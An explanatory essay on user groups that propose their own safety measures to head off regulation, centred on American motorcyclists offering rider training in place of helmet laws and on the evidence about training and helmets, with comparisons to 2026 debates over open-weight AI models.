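# User groups that propose their own safety measures to head off restrictions, from motorcycling to AI

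## What a user group's counter-proposal is

When a government considers banning or restricting something, the people who use it sometimes propose a safety measure of their own and ask officials to accept that instead. Motorcyclists facing helmet laws did this in the 1960s, and model aircraft flyers and computer security researchers did so later. In a recent example from artificial intelligence, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described, on July 20, 2026, renewed efforts inside the administration to shut out Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Within a week, supporters of open models had published a letter against prohibition, and the chipmaker Nvidia had launched a security alliance that offered to "pair openness with strong safeguards" (Nvidia, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*).

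### Terms

A user group is a group of people who use a technology, or a body that answers to them. Its counter-proposal is a safety measure it offers in place of a proposed ban or mandate. In *Democratizing Innovation*, von Hippel (2005) quotes the windsurfer Larry Stanley on the early days of jumping in Hawaii, when riders parted from their boards in mid-air and hurt their feet and legs. In 1978 Stanley remembered an experimental board with footstraps and tried it, and within a day or two others in a circle of about ten had fitted straps too. The footstraps were a safety measure by users but not a counter-proposal, since Stanley mentions no regulator or threatened rule.

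Other groups oppose a rule but propose little themselves. In June 2026 security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, urged the US government in a letter to reverse its restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported. They asked for rules based on scientific evidence, a democratic process and fair enforcement, according to SC Media, which counted 126 signatures. Although the signatories were users, their letter is closer to an objection than to a counter-proposal, because its demands concern how the government should regulate and commit the signatories to no new practice.

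Self-regulation means rules that a group writes for its own members and enforces, or says it enforces. The legal scholar Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, describes it as collective constraint that does not come directly from government, and classifies it on two scales. One runs from rules private to the group to rules approved by a minister or public authority. The other ranks rules by legal force, from binding rules with legal sanctions, through codes that apply unless an alleged offender can show that other conduct would have served as well, then norms backed by ostracism, to standards that members are free to ignore.

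A counter-proposal can fall anywhere on those scales, or outside them. Riders who ask a state to pay for training are proposing a public programme and need not write rules for themselves. Diamond traders, one of Ogus's examples, do keep order among themselves, but to save on the cost of contracts and enforcement, not to make a statute less likely by acting first.

A counter-proposal is a deflection when its main effect is to delay, weaken or remove a rule, with little reduction in harm. This definition doesn't depend on motive, since sincere people can produce a deflection and a purely tactical offer can reduce harm. The best direct evidence on how deflection happens concerns companies. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. They asked people how strongly they supported strict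 environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary effort by companies and asked again. The effort varied in depth (containers with 30 or 70 percent recycled content) and breadth (half the companies or all of them).

Breadth mattered more than depth. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) summarised, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing. That fell to 16 percent when the voluntary effort was broad but shallow, and to 4 percent when it was both broad and deep. These figures rest on stated attitudes about firms, and a simulation is quite different from a legislature, so they do not carry over to motorcyclists or hobby flyers. If the pattern does hold for them, user groups should find it harder than an industry does to head off regulation, because they can seldom promise that everyone in the hobby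 will take part. The experiments do show that a rule can lose its support before anyone has measured the harm.

### Users, makers and sellers

Von Hippel defines users as those who expect to benefit from using a product and manufacturers as those who expect to benefit from selling it. A firm can be both, like Boeing, which makes aircraft and uses machine tools. Users and manufacturers want different things from a bargain with government. Users want to keep using the product at a tolerable cost and risk, while manufacturers want the market to stay open and can accept a measure that leaves users' risk unchanged.

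In motorcycling, riders and manufacturers have separate organisations with similar names. The Motorcycle Riders Foundation grew out of a 1985 meeting in St. Louis of leaders of state motorcyclists' rights organisations, so it can fairly be called a user group. The Motorcycle Safety Foundation was founded in 1973 by six manufacturers: BSA, Harley-Davidson, Honda, Kawasaki, Suzuki and Yamaha. The Motorcycle Safety Foundation's *Honoring 50 Years of Rider Education and Training* (2023) puts enrolment in its courses at 10 million students. It also advertises half-hour sessions for people who want to try riding, which suggests that training is also a way to find new customers. This is not evidence against the courses as safety measures, but it does mean that riders who recommend training in place of a helmet law are recommending something that manufacturers already pay for and have their own reasons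 to like.

State programmes mix the parties further. Minnesota's relies on dealers, clubs and riders' rights organisations to promote its courses, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Minnesota Motorcycle Safety Program*, and consults motorcyclists through an advisory committee.

The July 2026 letter on open-weight models is harder still to classify. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) sorted most of the original signatories into chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, and venture funds. The model developers among them already published their weights. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, also signed, so a body with some claim to speak for open-source communities endorsed a text that companies had an interest in. Another signatory was Replit, a coding platform. *Top AI companies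 say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Replit builds its services on models and does not currently make its own, so it both uses models and sells what it builds with them. Judged by whom the signatories answer to, the letter was chiefly a counter-proposal from makers and sellers, though some users also signed.

An individual can also be both a user and a publisher, for example by downloading a model, retraining it for a new purpose and posting the result online. Users in many fields modify products. In studies collected by von Hippel, between 10 and nearly 40 percent of users developed or modified products, although about half of those studies did not set out to measure a representative rate. Software is unusual in how far a modification can spread. Strangers can copy a modified model any number of times, whereas a windsurfer who fits a bad footstrap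 endangers one rider.

### From harm to bargain

The cases tend to follow the same order. An official or legislator responds to a harm, or the fear of one, by threatening a rule, and the users reply with a counter-proposal. The two sides then reach a bargain, which may be a statute, an exemption or just a decision to wait. The result includes both what happened to the rule and what happened to the harm, and a group can get everything it wanted on the rule while the death rate stays the same.

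Sometimes the rule is already in force when the users make their offer. The US Congress tied highway safety money to state safety programmes in 1966, and by 1975 every state except California had a helmet law, according to *Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States*. By then, riders were mostly trying to undo a rule. At other times the threat is much vaguer than a bill. In July 2026, Axios described options that included a trade blacklist, a security advisory and an order making US companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches. Officials had already dropped each of these once.

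Counter-proposals take six main forms, and each depends on something that the group may not control.

| Form | What the group offers | What has to hold for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Courses that teach users to avoid the harm | The riskiest users enrol, and behave differently afterwards |
| Code of conduct | Written rules for safe use | Users know the rules, and someone acts on breaches |
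| Licence | Permission to use or copy, on conditions | The owner can find violators and is willing to pursue them |
| Technical safeguard | A device or software that blocks or limits the harm | Users cannot easily remove it, or do not want to |
| Reporting channel | A place to report accidents, flaws and near misses | People trust it enough to report, and someone fixes the fault |
| Request for exemption | Good conduct in return for freedom from the rule | The conditions separate careful users from the rest |

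Groups often combine these, and a proposal's label can suggest more than the proposal contains. In August 2026, members of Nvidia's alliance drafted a plan for confidential reporting of AI security incidents and near misses, with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says the scheme focuses on shared learning rather than blame or enforcement. Confidentiality may well bring in reports that a regulator would never see, but the scheme does not penalize operators who ignore the resulting advice.

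### Risk to oneself and risk to others

Much of the argument over motorcycle helmets has been about whether the state may protect people from themselves. *Paternalism in Historical Context* quotes British politicians who asked, in a 1956 debate on a helmet bill, whether "a man has a right to kill himself" or whether government should "protect the fool from his own folly". American riders' groups took the first position. In the fight over Pennsylvania's helmet law, the riders' organisation ABATE called helmet use "a matter of adult choice", according to *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*. Insurers and hospitals answered that employers, consumers and health care providers would pay for the extra injuries through lost work and higher medical costs.

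When the danger falls mostly on the users, a group can fairly claim a large say in how to manage it. Its members may accept a risk that other people would refuse, and they may prefer a training course to a helmet law even if the course saves fewer lives. This claim has limits, partly because other people may have to pay the hospital bills. A right to choose doesn't make a group's factual claims true, either. Opponents of the Pennsylvania law also argued that helmets raise the odds of spinal cord damage, and medical experts replied that there was no evidence for this.

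Consent is a much weaker justification when the danger falls on strangers. A drone pilot cannot accept a risk on behalf of the passengers in an airliner. Ogus reports a similar objection from legal scholars, who find a group's power to make its own rules harder to tolerate the more those rules affect third parties. A group that puts outsiders at risk has to show either that its measure protects them about as well as the threatened rule would, or that they gain from the freedom itself.

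The risks of open-weight models fall largely on people other than their users. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of the July letter, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. It then argues that outsiders benefit because open models help defenders against cyberattacks. Forlini reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed a ban on open models but thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells closed models. The two sides disagree about facts, and neither can settle the matter by appealing to freedom of choice.

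Motorcyclists can be hurt in their own crashes, so they have a strong reason to look for safety measures that work and to notice when one fails. People whose mistakes hurt someone else have less reason to do so, and the threat of a rule may be the main thing that keeps them interested in safety.

### Four questions

Four questions help distinguish a measure that lowers risk from one that only deflects restrictions: does it work when people follow it, whom does it reach, who enforces it, and what rule did it displace?

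It is hard to tell whether a voluntary safety measure works for the people who follow it. Riders who sign up for a safety course may already be more careful than others, so a low crash rate among graduates proves little until someone compares them with similar riders who did not take the course.

Reach is a matter of coverage, the share of the total harm that comes from people the group's measure reaches. This is different from the share of users who join. A flying club could enrol nine hobbyists in ten and still have low coverage if the reckless tenth causes most of the danger. As a rough rule,

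reduction in total harm = coverage × reduction among those reached.

A very effective safety measure that few people adopt can prevent fewer crashes than a weaker one that applies to nearly everyone. In a hypothetical example, a voluntary course halves crashes among the riders who take it, and those riders would otherwise have accounted for 10 percent of all crashes. The course then prevents 5 percent of crashes. A mandate that cuts crashes by only a fifth, but applies to riders who account for 90 percent of them, prevents 18 percent.

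A counter-proposal covers the users it claims to cover only if its rules are enforced. Groups that win freedom by good conduct attract free riders, who enjoy the freedom without following the rules. Ogus notes that informal control generally needs a group small enough for its members to keep meeting face to face, which describes a local flying club much better than the people who download an AI model. Penalties are also weaker for users than for professionals, because a professional body with licensing powers can end a career, while a rider expelled from a club still owns the motorcycle. Willingness to enforce may also depend on outside pressure. In the studies of advertising and commodity exchanges that Ogus surveys, self-regulatory bodies became aggressive only when they saw a threat of public intervention. If user groups behave the same way, a counter-proposal that permanently removes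 the threat also removes a reason to enforce the proposal's rules.

A counter-proposal should be compared with the harm that the threatened rule would have prevented, multiplied by the chance that the rule would have taken effect. Comparing it with doing nothing makes it look too good, and comparing it with a perfect law that nobody was going to pass makes it look too bad. In the invented example, accepting the course in place of the mandate prevents more crashes on average only if the mandate had less than about a 28 percent chance of passing (5 divided by 18). This calculation leaves out the drawbacks of the rule itself, which can be large. The security professionals who wrote in June 2026, for example, complained that the restrictions had taken the best models away from defenders. The calculation also assumes that we know what the rule would have been. That is hardly possible with the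 threats of July 2026, because a security advisory and a trade blacklist would have had very different effects.

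## Motorcyclists offer rider training in place of helmet laws, from 1966

American helmet laws spread because federal money depended on them. The Highway Safety Act, which President Johnson signed in September 1966, let the federal government set minimum standards for state road-safety programmes. A state that fell short could lose all of its federal safety funds and 10 percent of its highway construction funds, according to *A Case for Helmet Use*, which Livingston wrote while he was a senior official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Paternalism and Its Discontents* (Jones and Bayer, 2007), a history of the laws, notes that Congress did not debate the helmet provision.

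By 1969 the federal government already wanted rider training as well as helmets. The 1967 motorcycle standard, printed in *The Moving Forces Behind Motorcycle Legislation* (Flippin, 1969), called for helmets, a special riding examination, a motorcycle licence and regular inspections. Flippin interviewed Lewis Buchanan, the federal official in charge of motorcycle safety, who rode a motorcycle to work and belonged to the American Motorcycle Association (later renamed the American Motorcyclist Association). Buchanan thought "the real impact" would probably come from training, and regretted that only three or four states had applied for federal money for motorcycle projects.

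States complied quickly. Eleven had helmet laws when the standard came out, and 40 had them by the end of 1969. By 1975, the number requiring helmets for all riders had reached its peak of 47. *Repeal and Modification of Mandatory Motorcycle Helmet Legislation* (Lynn, 1978) explains that, of the other three states, California had never passed a law, Utah's law applied only above 35 miles per hour, and the Illinois Supreme Court had struck down that state's law in 1969. California's riders had defeated eight bills in eight years.

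In July 1975 the Secretary of Transportation announced that he intended to penalize all three. According to Cycle News (1975), California responded by citing its record in safety education, testing and licensing, and questioned the federal government's right to withhold the money. The response resembled the bargain that riders' groups would later propose, though it came from a state government. At the same hearings, a California riders' group made the claim about spinal injuries that opponents of Pennsylvania's law would later repeat. Lynn's review of more than 60 studies did not support that claim.

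Congress sided with the three states in May 1976, when it took away the Secretary's power to require helmet laws for riders aged 18 or over and the power to withhold construction money over any of the safety standards. Cycle World's *Up Front* (1976) credits the American Motorcycle Association and riders who wrote letters. ABATE of Wisconsin's *Groups Coming Together* credits the Huns, a Connecticut motorcycle club, with persuading a congressman to sponsor a bill. Reason's *Freedom Riders*, a sympathetic history from 2005, attributes the change mainly to states that resented federal mandates. None of the three accounts mentions a promise of training.

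By 1979, 27 states had repealed their laws or limited them to minors, and only 19 still had a universal law. Congress tried a milder penalty in 1991, shifting 3 percent of highway funds in states without a universal law, and repealed it in 1995 after riders lobbied again. Six states then dropped their universal laws between 1997 and 2003, though Louisiana restored its law in 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* reports that 20 states had universal laws in January 2008. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's table *Motorcycle helmet use laws* (2026) lists 17 and the District of Columbia. Michigan, Missouri and Nebraska dropped their universal laws after the 2008 count.

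### From repeal to an offer

ABATE began in the early 1970s among the staff of the magazine *Easyriders*, and the initials first stood for A Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments. In Wisconsin it grew out of clubs and motorcycle shops. Road riders there thought the American Motorcycle Association was mostly for racers and off-road enthusiasts, and two organizers of an earlier local group took over as co-directors of the state's ABATE in 1974. They held rallies that drew thousands, and within a few years persuaded the legislature to repeal the helmet law over the governor's veto. ABATE of Wisconsin's *The Helmet People* says the early members are still proud to be called "the helmet people".

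At that stage, riders demanded only repeal and proposed no alternative to helmet laws. Wisconsin's riders did, however, accept a $2 rise in a $5 registration fee to fund off-road parks they wanted, and by 1977 the fund held more than $1 million. States later paid for rider training the same way, with fees charged to riders and reserved for their benefit.

In some states ABATE came to stand for American Bikers Aimed Toward Education, and by the 2000s training was the standard answer to any proposed helmet law. The American Motorcyclist Association has given the fullest version of that answer. In an interview in *Helmet Laws and the AMA* (terHorst, 2021), the association's president, Rob Dingman, called it "a strong advocate of helmets and helmet use" and said it wanted adults to decide for themselves. It doesn't oppose helmet laws for minors. Instead of a mandate, it proposes rider education,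 better licensing and testing, campaigns against drunk riding, and campaigns to make drivers notice motorcycles.

The American Motorcyclist Association's *Voluntary Helmet Use* gives as its reason that "helmets and helmet laws do not prevent crashes". It cites federal figures for 2011, when about half of fatal motorcycle crashes involved another vehicle, often one turning in front of the motorcycle; 37 percent of the riders killed had been drinking; and 22 percent of riders in fatal crashes had no valid licence. Helmets do not remove these causes of death, but a riding course may not either. The drivers who turn in front of motorcycles have not taken the course, riders who passed it may still drink before riding, and unlicensed riders have probably avoided it.

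None of this explains why a state should not have both a helmet law and a training programme. Dingman's answer is that enforcing a mandate takes money, and he asked supporters whether they were "willing to lose funding for instructor training and rider education". This is not very convincing, because riders' own fees pay for much of the training, and a helmet law is cheap to enforce since officers can see from across the road whether a rider is wearing a helmet.

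The American Motorcyclist Association also opposes compulsory training for adults. Its *Motorcycle Rider Education* warns that a mandate would lengthen waiting lists, raise fees, wear out instructors with unwilling students and lead more people to ride without a licence. The association prefers insurance discounts and a licence on completion of the course. The warnings are plausible, particularly where courses are scarce. But the association is rejecting the form of its own measure that would reach the most riders, and voluntary training lets the least willing, who may also be the riskiest, skip the course.

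It is also unclear how many riders the groups spoke for. Lynn reported that 81 percent of Virginia motorcyclists favoured the state's universal helmet law in the late 1970s. The Congressional Research Service cites a later NHTSA survey in which 51 percent of motorcyclists supported such laws. The American Motorcyclist Association also answers to companies. Its corporate members include Harley-Davidson and the American divisions of four Japanese manufacturers, according to Schmitt (2012), who investigated the lobby for the news organization FairWarning. The manufacturers mostly encouraged helmet use but stayed out of the argument over laws for fear of offending customers.

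### What the states and manufacturers built

The counter-proposal did produce training programmes. By 2012, 47 states had set up rider education by law, typically funded by course fees and surcharges on motorcycle registrations and licences. More than 450,000 novices completed the Motorcycle Safety Foundation's basic course that year. The foundation's materials are the most widely used in the country, so in practice a riders' group that asked for state training was usually asking for a curriculum written by the manufacturers' own organisation.

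The federal government supported the arrangement. In 2000 NHTSA and the foundation produced a joint National Agenda for Motorcycle Safety, which called rider training the "centerpiece" of a full safety programme but also urged more use of approved helmets. In 2005 Congress created grants of about $6 million a year for motorcycle safety. A state qualified by meeting any two of six criteria, such as offering a training course, running an awareness programme for drivers, or spending riders' safety fees only on rider safety. None of the six required a helmet law. Before the bill passed, a spokesman for the Motorcycle Riders Foundation, the riders' lobby in Washington, predicted that with better training "you will see this fatality rate go down". Forty-four states and Puerto Rico received grants in the first year.

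The riders' groups took on few duties of their own. State agencies ran or supervised the programmes, and ABATE did not penalise riders who ignored the courses. The American Motorcyclist Association does require helmets in the races it sanctions. This is consistent with its politics, because racing is voluntary, but the association does not leave the choice to adults at its own events.

### Liberty and the public cost

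Opponents of helmet laws make their strongest case when they concede that helmets work. They argue that a freedom to make only sensible choices would be worth little. A Seattle court said in 1967 that freedom of choice includes "what the majority believes to be the wrong or unintelligent choice", provided that the choice does not affect the public welfare. Accident statistics also leave out what riders lose under these laws. Many riders describe riding bareheaded as central to a way of life, and they can judge its worth to them better than a legislator can.

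The American Motorcycle Association took this argument to court in Michigan and won. It claimed that the state's helmet law violated riders' rights to privacy, due process and equal protection, relying partly on the US Supreme Court's decision protecting the use of contraceptives. The state replied that it had an interest in keeping its citizens healthy and self-supporting. The appeals court answered that "this logic could lead to unlimited paternalism", and that highway safety would equally justify requiring people in cars to wear helmets.

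Most other courts disagreed, and a federal court in Massachusetts gave the best-known reply in 1972. The court said that after a crash, "society picks the person up off the highway", takes him to a public hospital, pays him unemployment compensation if he loses his job, and may end up supporting his family. The US Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion. Later studies estimated the costs of crashes. The Congressional Research Service reports that only about half of motorcycle crash victims have private health insurance, and that the public pays most of the medical costs of those who don't. One study it cites put the average cost at $302,000 for an injured rider without a helmet and $71,000 for an injured rider with one.

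But most of those costs come from lost work and a poorer quality of life, and riders bear a good part of both, so the burden on other people is smaller than the gap between the two figures suggests. The American Motorcyclist Association also says that riders are insured about as often as other road users and account for a tiny fraction of national health spending. Its insurance claim relies on studies from 1988 and 1992. Even if their findings still hold, they don't settle the matter, because the relevant cost is that of the head injuries helmets would have prevented, regardless of how many other road users are uninsured.

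The cost argument has a weakness too, since it has no obvious stopping point. Senator James Jeffords of Vermont asked at a hearing in 1989 whether the government should also prescribe diets, since better nutrition would save more money. Riders worry that the argument could be extended to motorcycling itself, which is the larger risk. Dingman mentions a 1998 attempt to bar motorcycles from Chicago's Lake Shore Drive and an earlier Senate campaign against high-performance motorcycles. Still, New York had a universal helmet law in 1979 and has one now, and motorcycles remain legal there.

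Jones and Bayer, who favour helmet laws, think the laws' supporters were wrong to rely on arguments about public cost. In their view, the real motive was concern for riders, and officials should have defended paternalism openly. They add that opponents who accept helmet laws for minors already concede that helmets protect people and that the state may sometimes overrule poor judgment. Riders' groups can concede both points and still oppose laws for adults, because they argue that adults are competent to decide for themselves.

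### Limits on the regulator

After 1995 the riders' lobby also worked to limit what NHTSA could say and pay for. In 1995 and 1996 the agency set aside $330,000 to inform states that were considering helmet laws, and it spent some of the money on a video in which crash survivors and a trauma doctor recommended helmets. The Motorcycle Riders Foundation obtained an early copy and gave it to allies in Congress as evidence that the agency was using riders' taxes to lobby against them. In 1998 Congress barred NHTSA from trying to influence state and local legislators on pending bills and allowed its staff to testify only if officially invited.

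The ban was one-sided in practice because riders' groups could still lobby state legislators, though there is a respectable case for keeping federal agencies out of state politics. Schmitt found that, over a decade, the American Motorcyclist Association had spent $3.8 million and the Motorcycle Riders Foundation $2.1 million on lobbying in Washington about helmets and other issues. In December 2011 Senator Frank Lautenberg prepared a proposal to restore financial penalties for states without helmet laws. Riders' groups alerted their members, and he dropped it before the committee considered it.

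In 2010 NHTSA earmarked $350,000 to help state police run checkpoints where they stopped motorcyclists and inspected their equipment. Police were partly looking for "novelty" helmets, which fail the federal standard and made up an estimated one in five helmets on the road. The American Motorcyclist Association asked the agency to suspend the grants, questioning whether the stops were legal or effective. The agency refused, and gave money to Georgia, whose police used it to monitor riders heading to a rally in Daytona Beach. Riders had some reason to resent stops that singled them out, although a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over similar checkpoints in New York. Congress ended federal funding for motorcycle-only checkpoints in its 2015 highway act.

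This campaign did more than argue for training. It would now be harder for a state that had kept its universal helmet law to deal with riders who wore a plastic shell to satisfy the police. Jeff Hennie, a lobbyist for the Motorcycle Riders Foundation, complained to Schmitt that the government did not want to put resources into training and accident prevention. By then, however, NHTSA had spent more than $30 million on training under the 2005 grant programme, more than 80 times what it had set aside for the checkpoints.

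### The terms of repeal, and Michigan

Most states that gave up universal helmet laws still require helmets for riders under a certain age, commonly 18 or 21. Delaware also requires them for two years after a rider qualifies. Only Illinois, Iowa and New Hampshire now have no helmet law. Several states that changed their laws after 1997 let adults ride without a helmet only if they carried $10,000 of medical insurance. Nebraska, which relaxed its law in 2024, exempts riders aged 21 or over who have completed a safety course, so the training that riders' groups had recommended became a condition for riding without a helmet there.

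Such a settlement came about in Michigan. The association won in court there in 1968, but the state soon had a universal helmet law again and kept it for more than four decades. The Michigan chapter of ABATE, by then American Bikers Aiming Toward Education, led the campaign to end it. According to Schmitt, its main arguments were personal liberty and the tourists that a repeal would attract. The legislature repealed the law in April 2012, although more than two dozen medical and public health groups opposed the bill and a poll found that 80 percent of the public wanted to keep the law.

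Reason's history of earlier repeals helps explain how a minority could win against numbers like these. Riders filled hearing rooms, wrote letters, and campaigned for and against candidates over helmet laws alone, while few of the people who told pollsters they supported the laws would change their vote over them. Legislators concluded that opposing the riders was not worth the trouble.

Michigan's new law lets motorcyclists ride without a helmet if they are at least 21, have at least $20,000 of medical insurance, and have either two years' experience as a licensed motorcyclist or a completed safety course. These conditions respond to the main objections to riding without a helmet, which are that young riders lack judgment, that the public pays for injuries, and that novices lack skill. The insurance condition is the weakest because, as the law's opponents pointed out, $20,000 would not come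 close to covering a catastrophic head injury. The American Motorcyclist Association rejects insurance conditions altogether because it thinks they treat riders as a burden on society.

All of these terms are hard to police. An officer enforcing a universal law needs only to see that a rider has no helmet, while one enforcing Michigan's would have to know the rider's age, insurance and licence history. Age limits alone have proved difficult to enforce. The Congressional Research Service notes that in states that required helmets only for minors, fewer than 40 percent of the minors killed were wearing one.

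Vince Consiglio, the president of ABATE of Michigan, was still defending the repeal four years later. He told Michigan Public that if a rider hits a car head-on at 50 miles an hour, "there's no helmet that can protect you". That may be true of the worst crashes, but the case for the old law rested on the many less severe ones. Before the repeal, state safety officials had predicted it would lead to at least 30 more deaths a year.

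## What trials and repealed laws showed about training and helmets

Riders' groups predicted that training would reduce deaths, and health officials predicted that repealing helmet laws would increase them. The evidence supports the officials' prediction much better, although some of the best-known figures are flawed.

### Who signs up for training

Self-selection biases comparisons of trained and untrained riders, because careful riders may be the most likely to enrol. In *A randomised control trial in the state of Victoria, Australia*, Sakashita, Ivers and colleagues (2015) cite research dating back to 1980 showing that riders who choose training differ from those who don't.

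The bias can also run the other way. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Entry-Level Motorcycle Rider Training and Motorcycle Crashes*, Vlahos, Laing and colleagues (2021) linked the training, licence, court and hospital records of 31,714 people in Maryland. Among trained and licensed riders who appeared in the crash records, 22 percent had crashed before they took the course, so some people may take it because they crashed. Trained riders were also more likely than untrained ones to have been arrested for drunk or drugged driving. But the records did not show how far anyone rode or drove, so trained riders may have spent more time on the road.

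*Motorcycle rider training for preventing road traffic crashes* (Kardamanidis, Martiniuk and colleagues, 2010), a Cochrane review, covered 23 studies of rider training, only three of which were randomised trials. Most of the others did little to allow for differences between trained and untrained riders, and many were small, followed riders for a short time, or relied entirely on police records or riders' own accounts. The reviewers could not tell whether training reduces crashes, injuries or offences, or which kind of course is best.

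One of the more encouraging American results came from California in 1998, when John Billheimer matched trained riders with similar untrained ones. Vlahos and colleagues report that, among novices with less than 500 miles' experience, the trained riders had half as many crashes for six months. After that the difference disappeared, and training did not reduce crashes among riders with more than 500 miles' experience. Self-selection does not explain this pattern very well, because a careful temperament should last longer than six months and should show up among experienced riders too. The course may have helped complete beginners until the untrained ones caught up, or its graduates may have ridden less at first.

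### Coaching in Victoria

A randomised trial deals with self-selection by assigning the training at random. VicRoads, the road agency of the Australian state of Victoria, paid for a trial of this kind for a coaching programme called VicRide. The agency wrote to people who had recently passed the motorcycle test, and 2,399 took part. All owned a motorcycle and had ridden at least 500 kilometres on public roads. The researchers assigned 1,232 to coaching and 1,167 to a control group, which could have the coaching after the trial ended.

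In the four-hour programme, an experienced coach took up to three riders along a planned route in stages of 15 to 20 minutes, stopping between stages to discuss the hazards they had met. The designers spent little time on handling skills because earlier research suggested that advanced skills training can make riders overconfident.

The coaching had no detectable effect on crashes. After 12 months, 11.5 percent of the coaching group and 11.7 percent of the control group had crashed, counting both police records and riders' own reports. Ivers, Sakashita and colleagues (2016), in *Does an on-road motorcycle coaching program reduce crashes in novice riders?*, report an adjusted odds ratio of 1.00 (95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.29). This is consistent with anything from a 22 percent fall in the odds of crashing to a 29 percent rise.

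Only about 60 percent of the riders offered coaching completed it, even though those who finished promptly received $50. Sakashita and colleagues kept the others in the coaching group for their main analysis because dropping them would have reintroduced self-selection, but keeping them dilutes any benefit to those who finished. They therefore also matched 671 riders who finished with 671 similar riders from the control group, and the results were broadly the same.

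Coached riders also reported riding more hours, feeling more confident and speeding more than the control group. They reported 9.5 percent fewer near misses after three months, but that difference had disappeared by 12 months. The researchers tested dozens of secondary outcomes, so one or two of these differences could be due to chance, and police records showed no significant difference in offences. Still, if a course makes people ride more and faster, the added risk can cancel out the benefit of what it teaches them about hazards. Sakashita and colleagues advised the state not to introduce VicRide, even as a voluntary programme.

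VicRide tested one four-hour session for licensed riders, while American riders' groups were mostly asking for beginner courses, such as Maryland's 17 hours of classroom and riding instruction. The trial also required 500 kilometres (about 310 miles) of riding experience, which excluded the newest riders, the group that seemed to benefit in California. Its null result does not rule out benefits from beginner courses or from a better course for licensed riders. NHTSA describes a 2014 Dutch experiment in which riders who took a "risk" course rode more safely under observation than a control group. They also spotted more hazards a few months later, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after 12 to 18 months. The experiment did not measure crashes, and VicRide's early drop in near misses shows that such gains may do little to reduce them.

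*Long-lasting virtual motorcycle-riding trainer effectiveness* suggests that training has had mixed results because courses traditionally taught vehicle control rather than hazard perception. But VicRide concentrated on hazards and still did not reduce crashes. Araujo, Illanes and colleagues (2017) judged training more favourably than the Cochrane reviewers did, listing it among the measures with evidence of effectiveness. It is hard to give that conclusion much weight when a large randomised trial found no benefit.

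### Compulsory courses for young riders

A compulsory course also avoids self-selection, because careful and careless riders both have to take it. In 2009 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance records, compared collision claims by riders under 21 in California, Florida, Idaho and Oregon, which required training at that age, with claims in 28 states that did not require it at any age. HLDI allowed for the type and age of the motorcycle, the rider's sex, traffic density and the size of the deductible. It also used claims by riders aged 30 to 59 to adjust for other differences between states, such as the length of the riding season.

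Claims were 10 percent higher in the states that required training. The difference was not statistically significant, and the published standard error implies a range from about 3 percent fewer claims to 25 percent more. If the adjustments worked, that is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit. HLDI suggested that the increase, if real, might have occurred because graduates in some states got a full licence at once and so spent less time on a learner's permit.

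The institute's affiliate, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), went further, saying the finding "contradicts the notion that motorcycle training courses reduce crashes", according to Claims Journal (2012). That conclusion was too strong, because the insurance records did not show which riders had trained, and HLDI had warned that its analysis could not show whether people who volunteer for a course have fewer crashes.

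Compulsory training might also save lives in a way that claim rates don't measure, by reducing riding. Kardamanidis and colleagues found signs that it stops some people from completing the licensing process, which may reduce crashes. If training works this way, it conflicts with the aims of riders who propose it to avoid restrictions. The American Motorcyclist Association opposes mandatory training partly because it expects it to discourage people from riding.

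NHTSA gives rider training two stars for effectiveness and describes its use as high because every state offers it. Thirty years of state programmes have produced very little evidence that training prevents crashes. Much of the research was too weak to detect a modest benefit, but a benefit large enough to replace a helmet law should have been easier to find.

### Florida before and after July 2000

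Helmets are easier to study than training courses. The Cochrane review *Helmets for preventing injury in motorcycle riders* concluded that helmets reduce the risk of head injury by 69 percent among riders who crash, and also reduce deaths. It found no sign that they cause neck injuries, although the studies on that point were weaker.

The effect of a helmet law is harder to measure, because some riders would wear helmets without one and others ignore it. Florida's repeal of its all-rider law provides the most detailed evidence. From July 1, 2000, riders aged 21 or over could legally ride without a helmet if they carried at least $10,000 of medical insurance. The figures below come from Ulmer and Northrup (2005), *Evaluation of the Repeal of the All-Rider Motorcycle Helmet Law in Florida*, a report for NHTSA, except the death rate in crashes, which comes from *Florida's weakened motorcycle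 helmet law*.

| Florida | Before repeal | After repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Riders in helmets that met the federal standard | 65% (1998) | 47% (2002) |
| Riders in helmets that did not | 35% | 6% |
| Riders without a helmet | almost none | 47% |
| Deaths a year (30 months either side) | 181 | 280 |
| Registered motorcycles | 219,486 | 293,393 |
| Deaths per 1,000 riders involved in crashes | 30.8 (1998–99) | 38.8 (2001–02) |
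| Motorcyclists admitted to hospital (30 months) | 3,567 | 4,986 |
| Hospital charges for head injuries, adjusted for inflation | $21 million | $44 million |

Deaths rose by 55 percent, but registrations rose by 34 percent, so some of the increase came from extra riding. Ulmer and Northrup calculated that the growth in registrations alone would have brought deaths to 242 a year. They subtracted this from the 301 deaths in 2002 and attributed the remaining 59 to other causes. But 242 is an average for the whole period after the repeal, so it should be compared with the actual average for that period, which was 280. That leaves an excess of 38 deaths a year, or 16 percent.

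Their time-series model gives a much larger effect. It used monthly deaths, controlled for registrations, and compared Florida with Georgia, which kept its helmet law. Florida's deaths rose by an average of 9.1 a month after the repeal, while Georgia's did not change significantly. That is about 109 deaths a year, roughly the whole of the increase, which would mean the extra motorcycles caused almost none of it. The true effect is probably smaller.

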